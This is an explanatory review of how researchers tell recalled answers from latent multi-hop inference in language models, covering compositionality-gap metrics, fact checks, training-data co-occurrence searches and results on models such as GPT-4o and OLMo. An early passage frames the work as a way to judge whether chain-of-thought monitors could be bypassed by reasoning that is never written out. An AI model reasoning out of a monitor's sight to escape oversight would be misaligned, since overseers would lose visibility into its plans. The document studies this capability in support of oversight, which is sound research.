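# Telling recalled answers from latent multi-step inference in language models

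## Recalled answers and inferred answers

A large language model stores many facts about the world while learning to continue text. Some questions require combining two of those facts. A model that correctly answers such a question, writing only the answer, may have combined the facts while answering, recalled an answer stored during training, or reached the answer from a few words of the question. The output looks the same in every case, so researchers have to run tests to find out which happened.

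*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Johansson was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the 1984 Games. Each of these is an atomic fact, or single hop, which is one stored relation between two things. Chaining them gives the composed fact that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in Johansson's birth year. The entity named in the question (Scarlett Johansson) is the head entity, e1. The unnamed entity that links the two facts (1984) is the bridge entity, e2, and the correct answer (United States) is the answer entity, e3. If r1 stands for "birth year of" and r2 for "host country of the Summer Olympics in", then r1(e1) = e2, r2(e2) = e3, and the composed fact is r2(r1(e1)) = e3.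 Papers call a question like this a two-hop question. Some call the head the "subject" or "source", and the answer the "tail" or "target".

Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Developers hope to supervise models by reading the reasoning steps that models write out before answering, known as chain of thought (CoT). As Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, argue, a model that cannot join even two familiar facts without writing would probably need to write out a complicated harmful plan as well, where a monitor could read it. (They also warn that trivia is an imperfect stand-in, since the facts behind a harmful act may sit in the prompt, where models combine them more easily.)

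The other concern is editing stored facts. Suppose an engineer corrects one, such as a birth year. The Olympics answer will also change if the model infers it from that fact, but not if the model stores the answer separately. Newly learned facts raise the same problem. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can learn who has become president and still fail to name the president's spouse, even though it has learned whom that person married.

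### Four explanations of a correct answer

Suppose the model replies "United States". The training data may have stated the composed fact directly, for example on a trivia page about celebrities born in Olympic years. The model then retrieves that answer without using the year 1984.

The model may also have answered from only part of the question. Yang and colleagues distinguish two such shortcuts. Johansson is an American actor, so her name and "United States" appear together in many documents, and the name alone can favour the right country. The words "hosted in the country of" can also favour the United States whatever name comes before them, because it is a common answer to questions about countries. This example is a bad test question because it allows both shortcuts. Yang and colleagues use it to illustrate the problem and exclude questions like it from their test set.

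The model may instead have reasoned in writing. Sometimes the reasoning is visible, as in the reply "1984, United States". Some commercial services hide a model's written reasoning from the user, so a reply of just "United States" may be the last line of a much longer text.

Finally, the model may have answered by latent inference, which means it retrieved 1984 internally and used it to retrieve the host country without writing out the intermediate step.

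Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results when an experimenter starts to interfere:

| Test | Composed fact stored | Part of the question is enough | Steps written or hidden | Latent inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each atomic fact alone | Either may be unknown | Either may be unknown | Both known | Both known |
| Search the training data for head and answer together | They co-occur | They co-occur, or the answer is a common one | They need not co-occur | They need not co-occur |
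| Delete the name, or the words about birth | Answer lost without the name | Answer survives at least one deletion | Answer lost both times | Answer lost both times |
| Prevent all written steps | Answer survives | Answer survives | Answer lost | Answer survives |
| Teach invented facts separately, then ask for the combination | Fails | No better than guessing | Succeeds only with writing | Can succeed |
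| Replace 1984 with 1988 inside the model | Still "United States" | Still "United States" | Follows the year in the written steps | Changes to "South Korea" |

No single row is enough to tell a recalled answer from an inferred one. For instance, a model can produce either kind without writing out steps, so forbidding written steps has to be combined with a search of the training data or a look inside the model.

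A model can also reach one answer by several routes at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a two-step route through Texas and shortcut reasoning alongside it. For an answer like that, the tester has to ask how much each route contributed, not just whether the model recalled or inferred it.

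### What one forward pass can do

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs one new token at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text once through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top, in what is called a forward pass. LLaMA 2 13B, an open model from 2023, has 40 layers. At each token position, every layer produces a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which the layer above takes as input. Lindsey and colleagues explain that each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which processes each position separately. According to earlier research, most stored facts are in the MLP parts. The top layer's hidden state at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token.

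The hidden state at position i after layer l, written h(l, i), depends only on h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, i), the states one layer below at the same position and earlier ones. Information therefore moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and only to the same position or later ones.

The Olympics question mentions Johansson but not 1984, so to infer the answer, the model must produce 1984 in some layer before a higher layer can look up who hosted the Games that year. Balesni and colleagues describe how this can fail. If the birth-year fact is in layer 20 and the Olympics fact is in layer 10, the pass has already left layer 10 by the time it produces 1984, and the lookup cannot happen. If training scattered facts evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs of facts would be in the right order, and somewhat more if the model stores some facts in several places. Written reasoning removes this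 problem because once the model outputs "1984", that token joins the input, and the next pass has it available from the bottom layer.

Measurements on real models broadly fit this account. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used a technique that turns a hidden state into a short description in words, and recorded the layer at which each entity first became readable. For two-hop questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge appeared at layer 8 on average, at the end of the phrase describing it, and the answer at layer 17, at the end of the question. These averages cover only the cases where the entity could be read, which were 49% for the bridge and 71% for the answer. They then took questions the models had answered incorrectly, copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let the pass continue. For up to 66% of these questions,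 at least one such copy produced the right answer. That figure is an upper bound on what the repair can achieve, because it uses the best pair of layers for each question, chosen afterwards. Still, it suggests that in many failures the model computed the bridge, but at too late a layer to use it.

Latent inference can fail for at least one reason other than lateness. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented symbols, so that they controlled everything it saw. The lower layers built the bridge correctly even for questions the model got wrong, but the upper layers failed to use it to look up the second fact. When a model learns an atomic fact, its lower layers already produce the answer, and the upper layers only have to convert it into output. Training on atomic facts therefore doesn't teach the upper layers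 to look up a fact from a bridge. The model succeeded when the second fact in the chain had also been the second step of some two-hop training example, and it failed when that fact had appeared in training only by itself.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on chains of up to four facts. In the longer chains, the final answer often became readable at an earlier layer than the bridge, but they saw no such inversion with two facts. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select from them. A stored composed fact would also be expected to make the answer readable before the bridge, so in chains of three or more facts, the order in which they appear is weak evidence for either recall or inference.

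### Associations that training builds by itself

Even if we were certain that no training document mentions both Johansson and the United States, a correct answer might not come from inference at the moment of answering. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) give a reason for this doubt in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*.

In one study, researchers trained small models on facts of the form a→b and b→c, and held back every combination a→c from training. They also included an exercise, b→b, in which the model repeats b, the bridge between the two facts. The simplest model has a single layer. Each token in the question contributes one score for each possible answer, and the model adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total, so it cannot do one lookup and then another. It still answered the held-back combinations, very reliably when each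 starting entity a had only one first relation, and less reliably as the number of relations grew.

This happens because training tends to produce a table of scores with as much shared structure as possible (in mathematical terms, a matrix of low rank). The row for b has high scores for both b and c. The row for a must have a high score for b, and sharing structure with b's row raises its score for c somewhat as well. This transfer does not happen without the repetition exercise. Lin and colleagues prove both results for the simplest case.

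In the running example, a model could learn "Johansson, 1984" from one document and "1984, United States" from another, and training could strengthen a direct link from Johansson to the United States as a side effect. That link would already be in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before the question is asked, so the model would have nothing left to infer. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this in full-sized language models too. They trained the models further on single facts only, then gave them prompts with the linking relation missing, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which doesn't mention an author. The correct city became more probable, and the rise was larger for questions that the models now answered correctly than for those they still got wrong.

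So an answer counts as latent inference only if the model produces the bridge while answering and the answer depends on it. Even a thorough search of the training data cannot establish this. Two relevant tests are deleting the linking relation from the question and changing the bridge inside the model. How much the distinction matters depends on the purpose. An overseer worried about conclusions that nobody wrote down has reason to worry about both kinds of answer. If someone edits Johansson's birth year, an inferred answer will change accordingly, but a ready-made association may well not.

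### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues gave the problem its standard measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The procedure is simple. Ask the model for each atomic fact, ask the two-hop question, and keep only the cases where it gets both atomic facts right. The compositionality gap is the share of those cases in which the two-hop answer is wrong:

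gap = (both atomic facts right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both atomic facts right)

The Compositional Celebrities dataset has 8,693 questions of 17 types. Fourteen types are about a celebrity's country of birth, such as its capital, calling code or currency, and three are about the year of birth, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year. The questions were meant to combine familiar facts in ways that training text was unlikely to contain, but later checks against real training data contradicted that assumption for most of them.

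Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, the leading models of the time. They found a substantial gap that did not shrink as models grew. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners (2024)* summarizes this lack of improvement with scale, the finding that alarmed people most.

Results from newer models weaken that conclusion but do not overturn it. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on four tasks, which included arithmetic and translation as well as facts. It fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but did not improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Models that reason in writing had smaller gaps than comparable models that do not. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 and 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

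In October 2026 Detkov and colleagues reported results for recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off. On real-world facts that the models demonstrably knew, they answered 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly, which is a gap of 36–63%. With chains of four facts or more they managed at most 12%. When the prompt itself supplied the facts, under invented names, the same models got every two-hop question right. Joining two facts is evidently well within their reach, and the difficulty comes when both have to come out of memory. (Percentages from different papers do not line up exactly, since the questions and prompts differ.)

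The gap counts every correct two-hop answer as a success, so a model that has memorised the composed fact narrows it as much as one that infers the answer. The true rate of failed inference can therefore be higher than the gap indicates, and a gap that falls from one generation of models to the next may reflect better inference or more memorised text. Yang and colleagues use a stricter ratio, latent composability, which excludes questions that a model could have guessed or answered by writing out the bridge. Both measures require first showing that the model knows each atomic fact, and a single correct reply is weak evidence of that.

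## Checking that the model knows each fact

If a model never learned Scarlett Johansson's birth year, its wrong answer to the Olympics question is no evidence of whether it can combine facts. The compositionality gap therefore counts only questions where the model gets both atomic facts right. Recent work still uses this filter. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), for example, applies it to 26 sets of two-hop questions, so that the remaining errors reflect a failure to combine facts rather than missing knowledge.

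### Asking for the facts

Yang and colleagues write their queries as unfinished sentences, and their single-fact checks reuse the wording of the two-hop query. For example, the Olympics query opens with "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and breaks off just before the name of the host country. One check asks only for the birth year, with the unfinished sentence "The year Scarlett Johansson was born in is". The other check keeps the query's ending but opens with "In 1984" instead of the phrase about Johansson. If the model passes both checks but fails the two-hop query, unfamiliar wording is probably not the reason.

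Each relation had four templates, which gave 16 combinations per question type, and each question used one combination drawn at random. This evens out the effect of wording over thousands of questions, but any single reply may still be right or wrong because of how the question was phrased. With a smaller question set, it is better to ask for each fact in all four wordings and require, say, three correct replies. A stricter threshold leaves fewer questions, but the model knows the remaining facts better. Experimenters should choose the threshold before seeing any two-hop results, because otherwise they could easily pick the one that gives the result they like best.

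Researchers should also choose the scoring rule in advance. Yang and colleagues took alternative names for each entity ("US" for "United States") from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They ignored capitalization, accents, articles and punctuation, and marked a reply correct if any accepted name appeared in it as a whole word or phrase. This rule is lenient enough to accept a reply that lists the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom as options, so they used a separate rule to exclude such replies. In their tests on real-world facts, Balesni and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each reply with the reference answer. A model grader can accept names that nobody listed, but it can also make mistakes, so someone needs to check a sample of its grades by hand.

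The reference answers can be wrong too. When every open model failed on a single fact, Yang and colleagues found that either the database's answer list contained an error or the fact was obscure, and they dropped the question.

The fact check must use the same conditions as the two-hop test, so if the two-hop question forbids written reasoning, the check must too. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that written reasoning lets models produce single facts that are otherwise effectively out of reach, even though recalling a single fact requires no intermediate steps. The paper identifies two causes: the extra tokens give the model more computation whatever their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. A fact check that allowed reasoning would count such facts as known. The model would then fail the two-hop question because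 it couldn't recall a fact, and the experimenter would wrongly record a failure to combine facts.

### Latent composability

With the known facts established, the measure that Yang and colleagues use is a simple ratio:

latent composability = (usable questions with both atomic facts right and the two-hop answer right) ÷ (usable questions with both atomic facts right)

If every question were usable, this would be one minus the compositionality gap. A question is unusable if the model writes out the bridge before the answer or lists several candidates. Yang and colleagues also exclude a question as guessable if the model answers it correctly and still does so when the prompt leaves out the name or the whole description of the bridge.

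The guessing rule removes only questions that the model answered correctly. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 30 of the two-hop questions correctly, 10 of which it also gets right with the name deleted. Excluding those 10 lowers the score from 30 ÷ 100, or 30%, to 20 ÷ 90, or 22%. The model may have inferred some of the 10 excluded answers, so the measure tends to underestimate latent inference. A published result should report the number of questions at each stage so that readers can see how much the exclusions matter.

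The denominator also differs between models. GPT-4o correctly answered slightly more of Yang and colleagues' questions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did (438 against 434), but its latent composability was lower (7.6% against 8.4%), which implies denominators of roughly 5,800 and 5,200. A model that knows more facts is scored on more questions, and the additional ones may be harder.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a large model knows every fact that a small model knows, and many more:

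| Model and questions | Both facts known | Two-hop answer right | Latent composability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, its own known questions | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Large model, its own known questions | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Large model, the 400 that both models know | 400 | 200 | 50% |

The small model seems better at combining facts only when the two models are scored on different questions. Yang and colleagues therefore compare models by *comparative latent composability*, which is the same ratio restricted to questions where every model in the comparison knows both facts and no model's answer is guessable or unusable. This restriction leaves fewer questions, all about facts that even the least knowledgeable model has learned, so adding one weak model to the comparison can change every model's score.

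### Known facts are a selected sample

Even for a single model, the questions for which it knows both facts tend to be about famous people and events, and models may well combine facts about famous things more easily. If so, the measured rate overstates how well the model would combine a randomly chosen pair of facts if it knew both.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives a general formula for this kind of bias. Its subject is different (studies that examine written reasoning only where the final answer was right), but the algebra carries over. For each question, let k be the chance that the model knows both facts, and c the chance that it would combine them if it did. Then:

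(average c among known questions) − (average c among all questions) = covariance of k and c ÷ average k

Suppose half the questions are about famous entities, with k = 90% and c = 40%, and the other half are about obscure ones, with k = 30% and c = 10%. The average of c over all questions is 25%. Three quarters of the known questions are about famous entities, so the measured rate is 32.5%. If k and c were unrelated, their covariance would be zero and the filter would not bias the measured rate.

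The filter is still worth using, because without it, a model that doesn't know one of the facts is counted as failing to combine them. But the result applies only to the facts that passed the filter. Reporting scores separately for well-known and obscure entities shows how much this selection matters. Well-known entities are also harder to test, because someone is more likely to have written down the composed fact about them.

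### Estimating the rate from published averages

Papers sometimes report only average accuracies, without saying for which questions the model had both facts right, but the averages still allow a rough estimate of how often it did. In a semi-synthetic test, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (trained it further for a short period) on invented facts about fictional people, then asked two-hop questions that combined these with real facts the model already had. After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered more than 99% of questions about the invented facts and about 65% of those about the real facts. Without written reasoning, it correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions.

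If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, the model knows both for 0.99 × 0.65, or about 64%, of the questions. Dividing 20% by 64% gives a success rate of about 31% where both facts are known. Out of 100 questions, the model answers 20 correctly, fails 44 despite knowing both facts, and fails 36 because it lacks a fact, so missing knowledge accounts for nearly half of its failures.

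Independence is a safe assumption here only because the model knows almost all the invented facts. The share of questions with both facts known must therefore lie between 64% and 65%, however the two kinds of knowledge are related. If the model had known 65% of each kind, the share could have been anything from 30% to 65%, which would have made the estimate nearly useless.

The estimate also assumes that the model never answers a two-hop question correctly without knowing both facts. If it guessed correctly on a tenth of the 36 questions where it doesn't know both, only about 16 of the 20 correct answers would come from questions where it does, and the rate would fall to about 26%.

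Averaging is another problem, because the published figures are averages over 17 datasets with 63 types of question, and accuracy varies widely between categories. Suppose there were only two categories, equally large. In one, the model knows both facts for 90% of questions and answers 36% of the two-hop questions. In the other, it knows both facts for 40% and answers 4%. The averages are 65% and 20%, close to the real ones, and their ratio is again 31%. But the model combines known facts 40% of the time in the first category and 10% in the second, and the average of those two rates is 25%. The 31% is the rate for all known questions pooled together, and may not describe any one category well. Anyone with the individual replies should count the questions directly.

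### A fact the model can state but not use

Another weakness of the figure of more than 99% for the invented facts is that Balesni and colleagues tested the facts with the same questions they had used in training. A model can produce a fact when the question is worded one way and fail when it is worded differently.

A model trained on "A is B" often cannot name A when asked about B, which researchers call the reversal curse. If training text mostly says that a certain author wrote a certain novel, the model may name the novel when given the author, but not the author when given the novel. A two-hop question that starts from the novel requires the model to recall the author from the novel, so the fact check must test each fact in the direction the question uses it, from head to bridge and from bridge to answer.

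Even in the right direction, small changes of wording can matter. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning a fact from learning to retrieve it by training two copies of a small open model, Pythia-410M, in two stages. They first taught both copies the same 1,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals. One copy saw them only as statements, and the other saw them in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Then both copies received identical training on 1,000 new pairs, all written as "The capital of X is Y". Finally, the researchers asked for 300 of the new capitals in eight ways, six of which appear here, with results averaged over eight repetitions of the whole training:

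| Prompt | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

The statement-only copy had stored the capitals, and a tester who used only the first prompt would conclude that it knew nearly all of them. With only the last prompt, the tester would conclude that it had learned nothing. Changing the final colon of the last prompt to "is" raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 94.8%. With four times as much training on the new facts, accuracy with the colon was still 0%.

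Jang and colleagues also repaired the failure without changing the list prompt. They replaced the hidden state just before the answer with the one that the ordinary statement produces, and accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. A hidden state from a prompt about a different country raised it to 95.1%, so the replacement was not simply supplying the missing capital.

These are small models that saw each new fact about eleven times, in a single form. Recall of facts that appear all over the web in many phrasings probably depends less on the wording of the prompt. The effect also varied between models. After the same statement-only training, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 60.3% on the list prompt and Llama-3.2-1B got 4.8%. Jang and colleagues did not test two-hop questions. Still, their result suggests that in experiments that teach invented facts, some apparent failures to combine facts could be failures to retrieve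 a fact from an unfamiliar phrase. Two-hop questions often contain possessives such as "Russ's spouse", and both copies did badly on the possessive prompt.

Testing several wordings partly solves this problem, but it cannot fully test the second hop, because no single-fact question makes the model look up a fact about a bridge it has only computed internally. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but in most settings they rarely gave the right date when asked for the birthday of the person's friend. The bridge was always one of 100,000 individuals, so the models had almost no chance of guessing it.

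In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built models that run the same layers more than once and trained them to predict every token of a synthetic corpus, as real language models are trained to do. During training, accuracy on two-hop questions with new bridges rose and then declined. The decline occurred in the second hop, while the models still recalled both facts. A model can therefore pass the same fact check at two points in its training but differ greatly in how well it combines the facts.

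### Supplying both facts in the prompt

When a model knows both facts but still fails the two-hop question, the experimenter can test why by writing both facts into the prompt and asking the same kind of question, again without allowing written reasoning. If the model now succeeds, it can combine two facts of this kind, and it failed earlier because it didn't retrieve them from memory in a usable form. If it still fails, it is at least partly struggling to combine the facts or understand the question, so the original failure is poor evidence about memory.

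The prompt needs decoys, or the model could pick out the only plausible answer without following the chain. Balesni and colleagues surrounded the relevant pair of facts with ten other pairs and shuffled the order. Llama 3 8B answered some of these questions without written reasoning, but performed at chance when it had learned both invented facts from separate training documents. The researchers suggest that the task is easier with both facts in the prompt because attention can reach them at once, without retrieving either from the MLP layers.

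Detkov and colleagues added 16 decoy chains with the same relations as the real one, and gave the entities invented names so the models could not rely on memory. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models got at least 94% right on chains of up to three facts, far above their scores on two-fact questions answered from memory. At six facts, Kimi fell to 29% and the others to chance. With real names in the prompt, accuracy at six facts was 36–71%, presumably because the models could also draw on memory. A control with real names therefore doesn't separate recall from the ability to combine facts given in the prompt.

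Success on the control shows only that the model can combine facts it can read, which is easier than looking up a second fact from a bridge entity that the model has represented only internally. This rules out a general inability to combine facts, but it does not identify which lookup failed.

Some models fail the control itself. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens of web text. Some were transformers, the standard design, and the rest replaced attention with alternatives that need less compute. The test prompt gives the birth years of three people, then names three more people and says which of the first three each one shares a birth year with. It then asks when one of the second three was born. The names and years are random, so the model can't answer from memory, and guessing among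 the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

Almost every model stayed within five percentage points of that figure. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. If a model guesses evenly among the three answers when it fails to combine the facts, a score of 50% means it combines them on only a quarter of the questions, since 25% + 75% ÷ 3 = 50%. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made no noticeable difference.

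In a companion test, the prompt stated five people's birth years and asked for one of them in the same words. Every model scored 99.1–100% when there was no unrelated text, so reading the facts was not the obstacle.

Allen-Zhu tested base models, which are trained only to predict text, while Detkov and colleagues tested recent, far more capable systems. Because models differ this much, the control should be run on each one rather than its outcome assumed from results on others. If a model guesses even when both facts are in the prompt, its failure on facts from memory tells us little about how it stores or retrieves them.

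## Searching training data for the combined fact

Even if a model passes the fact checks and answers the two-hop question correctly, its training data may still have contained the composed fact. Researchers can check by searching the training text for co-occurrence, that is, documents that mention both the head entity and the answer entity. If no document mentions both Scarlett Johansson and the United States, no document states that the United States hosted the Olympics in Johansson's birth year.

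### Running the search

A document may call the answer "United States", "US", "USA" or "America", so the researcher first lists every alias of the answer and of the head. Yang and colleagues looked for documents that contained any Wikidata alias of the head together with any Wikidata alias of the answer, and discarded a question if they found even one such document. If the head has three names and the answer has five, the search covers 15 pairs.

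Researchers should read through the aliases before using them. Yang and colleagues ignored capitalization, so "US" also matched the word "us", which most long pages contain. Their aliases for the golfer Jack Nicklaus include "Bear". Loose aliases like these lead researchers to discard questions they could have kept. A missing alias does more damage, because a question stays in the test even though the training text gave its answer under another name.

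The researcher must also decide how close together the names have to be. The most relevant unit is the training sequence, the stretch of text a model processes at once during training. Developers rarely publish how they cut documents into sequences, so Yang and colleagues searched whole documents. This is the stricter choice if sequences never cross document boundaries, because any two names in the same sequence are also in the same document. But if a developer packs several short documents into one sequence, a document search will miss names that appear in the same sequence but in different documents.

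Running the same search for the atomic facts is also useful. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if the head and bridge appeared together at least once in Dolma, a public training corpus, and the bridge and answer did too. This shows that the model could have learned each fact from text of this kind, and that the search can find the names. Without this check, the search might fail to find the head and answer together only because the corpus spells the head's name differently.

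### Search tools and open training data

Yang and colleagues searched with What's In My Big Data, an index of several public corpora. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) report that older indexes like this one have gone offline or require users to host them. They describe infini-gram as the only public search service for a training corpus of this size, although a related project, infini-gram mini, also offers one.

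| | infini-gram | infini-gram mini |
|---|---|---|
| Text covered | Training data of OLMo 2 (4.6 trillion tokens), and older corpora such as RedPajama, C4 and the Pile | Seven crawls of the public web from January to July 2025, DCLM-baseline and the Pile |
| Query | Several names joined by AND and OR | One string |
| Capitalization | Must match | Must match |
| Distance between names | Up to 1,000 tokens | No two-name search |

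In infini-gram, OR takes precedence over AND, so the query "Scarlett Johansson AND United States OR USA" finds text that mentions Johansson near either name for the country.

A count of zero can be wrong, however. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, the engine counts two names only if they are within 100 tokens of each other, a limit that users can raise to 1,000. Recent models train on sequences of 8,000 tokens or more, so a single sequence can contain both names too far apart to be counted. The engine also takes a random sample of documents when a name has more than 50,000 matches, a threshold that users can raise to 500,000. If "United States" appears in 50 million documents and the engine examines 500,000, each document that also names Johansson has a 1% chance of being in the sample. With 20 such documents, the engine would miss all of them 82% of the time (0.99²⁰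 ≈ 0.82).

A slower method largely avoids both problems. The researcher retrieves every document that contains the rarer name, usually the head, and searches the text for the other name with an ordinary script. This is practical for a minor politician but not for the University of Washington, whose name occurs 2.3 million times in RedPajama alone. It is the only method available with infini-gram mini because, according to the tool's *API Endpoint* documentation, each query is a single string. infini-gram returns up to 10,000 tokens per document, and infini-gram mini returns up to 10,000 characters on either side of a match.

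Researchers can search a model's training data only if it is public. In its November 2025 *Olmo 3* announcement, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also makes OLMo 2, promised full traceability back to the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models of up to 375 billion parameters, released with their pretraining text and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For later training stages, the developers published programs for regenerating the data rather than the data itself, so a search of the released text does not cover everything the models were trained on. Later stages can add new sources. For example, the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists a separate pool of text for a stage called midtraining, part of it synthetic (written by other models).

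infini-gram's online service has no index for these newer models, so researchers must build their own. That takes a lot of storage. infini-gram's *Python Package* documentation gives the size of its index for one web corpus of 4.3 trillion tokens as 33 TiB. infini-gram mini's index of the same corpus is about a fifth of that size.

### How the SOCRATES questions were chosen

Yang and colleagues used co-occurrence searches to build SOCRATES (short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), a set of 7,232 two-hop questions. They first chose relations that pair well-known facts nobody would have much reason to write down together, such as a person's birth year and the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. They rejected combinations like the creator of a novel's main character, who is usually the novel's author. They also left out relations with several answers, such as a person's children,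 and relations that change over time, such as a company's chief executive.

They then removed questions where the head and answer had some other obvious connection. The Johansson question fails because the host country is also the country where Johansson was born. For questions with a country as the bridge, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the question if either model guessed correctly. The University of Washington's country is too easy to guess, but the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea, passes.

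This left about 100,000 candidates for the search. Most of the models the researchers planned to test had secret training data, so they searched six public corpora as a proxy. Developers had used these corpora to train models such as OLMo, BLOOM, T5 and GPT-2, and together they contain about 4.8 billion different documents. Only about 32,000 candidates had a head and answer that never appeared in the same document. Questions with a year as the bridge vastly outnumbered the others, so the researchers kept only a sample of the year questions. The final set has 17 relation types.

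### Scores of the 2024 models

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families, all available by 2024. They gave each question as a blank to fill in, and told the instruction-tuned models to write only the answer, without explanation. The two models with the most correct answers had these latent composability scores:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
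| Country | 166 | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Year | 6,975 | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| City or university | 91 | Too few to compare | Too few to compare |
| All | 7,232 | 7.6% | 8.4% |

The overall scores are nearly the same as the scores on years because years are the bridge in 96% of the questions. If countries and years had each been the bridge in half of the scored questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%.

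With written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 92.8%, and scores varied much less between types of bridge. Models could also answer in writing almost every question they could answer latently. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed with written reasoning, it had written the wrong bridge 96% of the time. In another test, the researchers told Claude to think step by step internally and prompted it to work out the birth year and use it, but it still scored only 6.1%.

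Larger models did somewhat better. On questions where both models in a pair knew the atomic facts, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. The 2026 models that Detkov and colleagues tested have since done much better than these models when answering without written reasoning, although on a different set of questions.

The reason the models did so well with countries is unclear. Yang and colleagues suggest that training text may combine facts about countries more often, which would give models practice at joining them, but they did not test this. The proxy corpus may also have missed documents that the models were trained on. To check for this, they looked up the country questions in Google Search, which covered roughly 400 billion documents, and removed every question whose head and answer appeared together anywhere. This left only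 five models with at least 30 questions to score. Their latent composability fell by an average of 3% of its original value, which would take a score of 84.5% to about 82%. Missed documents are therefore unlikely to explain most of the high country scores, though the sample is small and the researchers did not report this check for the year questions.

The country scores have another weakness. A model as capable as GPT-4o may be able to guess a country from a name even when GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku could not. The model would then have to recall only one fact, such as the country's national anthem.

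Yang and colleagues also measured the combined effect of their precautions. They built a second set with almost the same mix of relation types but no filters, and they did not exclude guesses or answers in which the model wrote out the bridge. Average latent composability was about three times as high, which is good evidence that careless tests exaggerate latent inference. But they removed every precaution at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from co-occurrence. The unfiltered questions probably also involved more famous people and events, which models may be better at reasoning about.

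### Co-occurrence in the Compositional Celebrities questions

Yang and colleagues also checked Press and colleagues' questions against one version of the Dolma corpus. They found the celebrity and the answer together in at least one document for 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3%). They searched only this corpus and did not use every alias, so a fuller search would probably find more such questions.

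The share varied between the 17 question types. It was 100% for capitals, but only 20.5% for the Urdu name of the birth country. It was also 100% for the country's rounded latitude and longitude, but those answers are short numbers that appear in all sorts of documents about a celebrity, so a hit is very weak evidence that anyone wrote down the composed fact. Without these two types, the overall share is still 83.5% (6,479 of 7,757).

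GPT-3 may therefore have recalled some of its correct answers on this set, so the published compositionality gap may be too low. The search cannot show how many answers GPT-3 recalled, because a document can name a celebrity and a capital city without connecting them.

### Checking OLMo 7B against its own training sequences

Yang and colleagues could search the actual training data of one model, OLMo 7B, instead of a proxy. Its developers had released the exact sequences it saw at every training step, along with 557 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps. The researchers indexed all the sequences and kept only two-hop questions whose head and answer never appeared in the same sequence. They then tested every checkpoint on each two-hop question and its two single-fact questions. They dropped the two-hop question if the model seemed to be guessing or gave an unusable answer at any checkpoint.

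That left 110 questions for which the model got both atomic facts right at some point. It also got the two-hop answer right at some point for 13 of them (11.8%). For 12 of those 13, the model began giving the correct two-hop answer only after it had learned both atomic facts.

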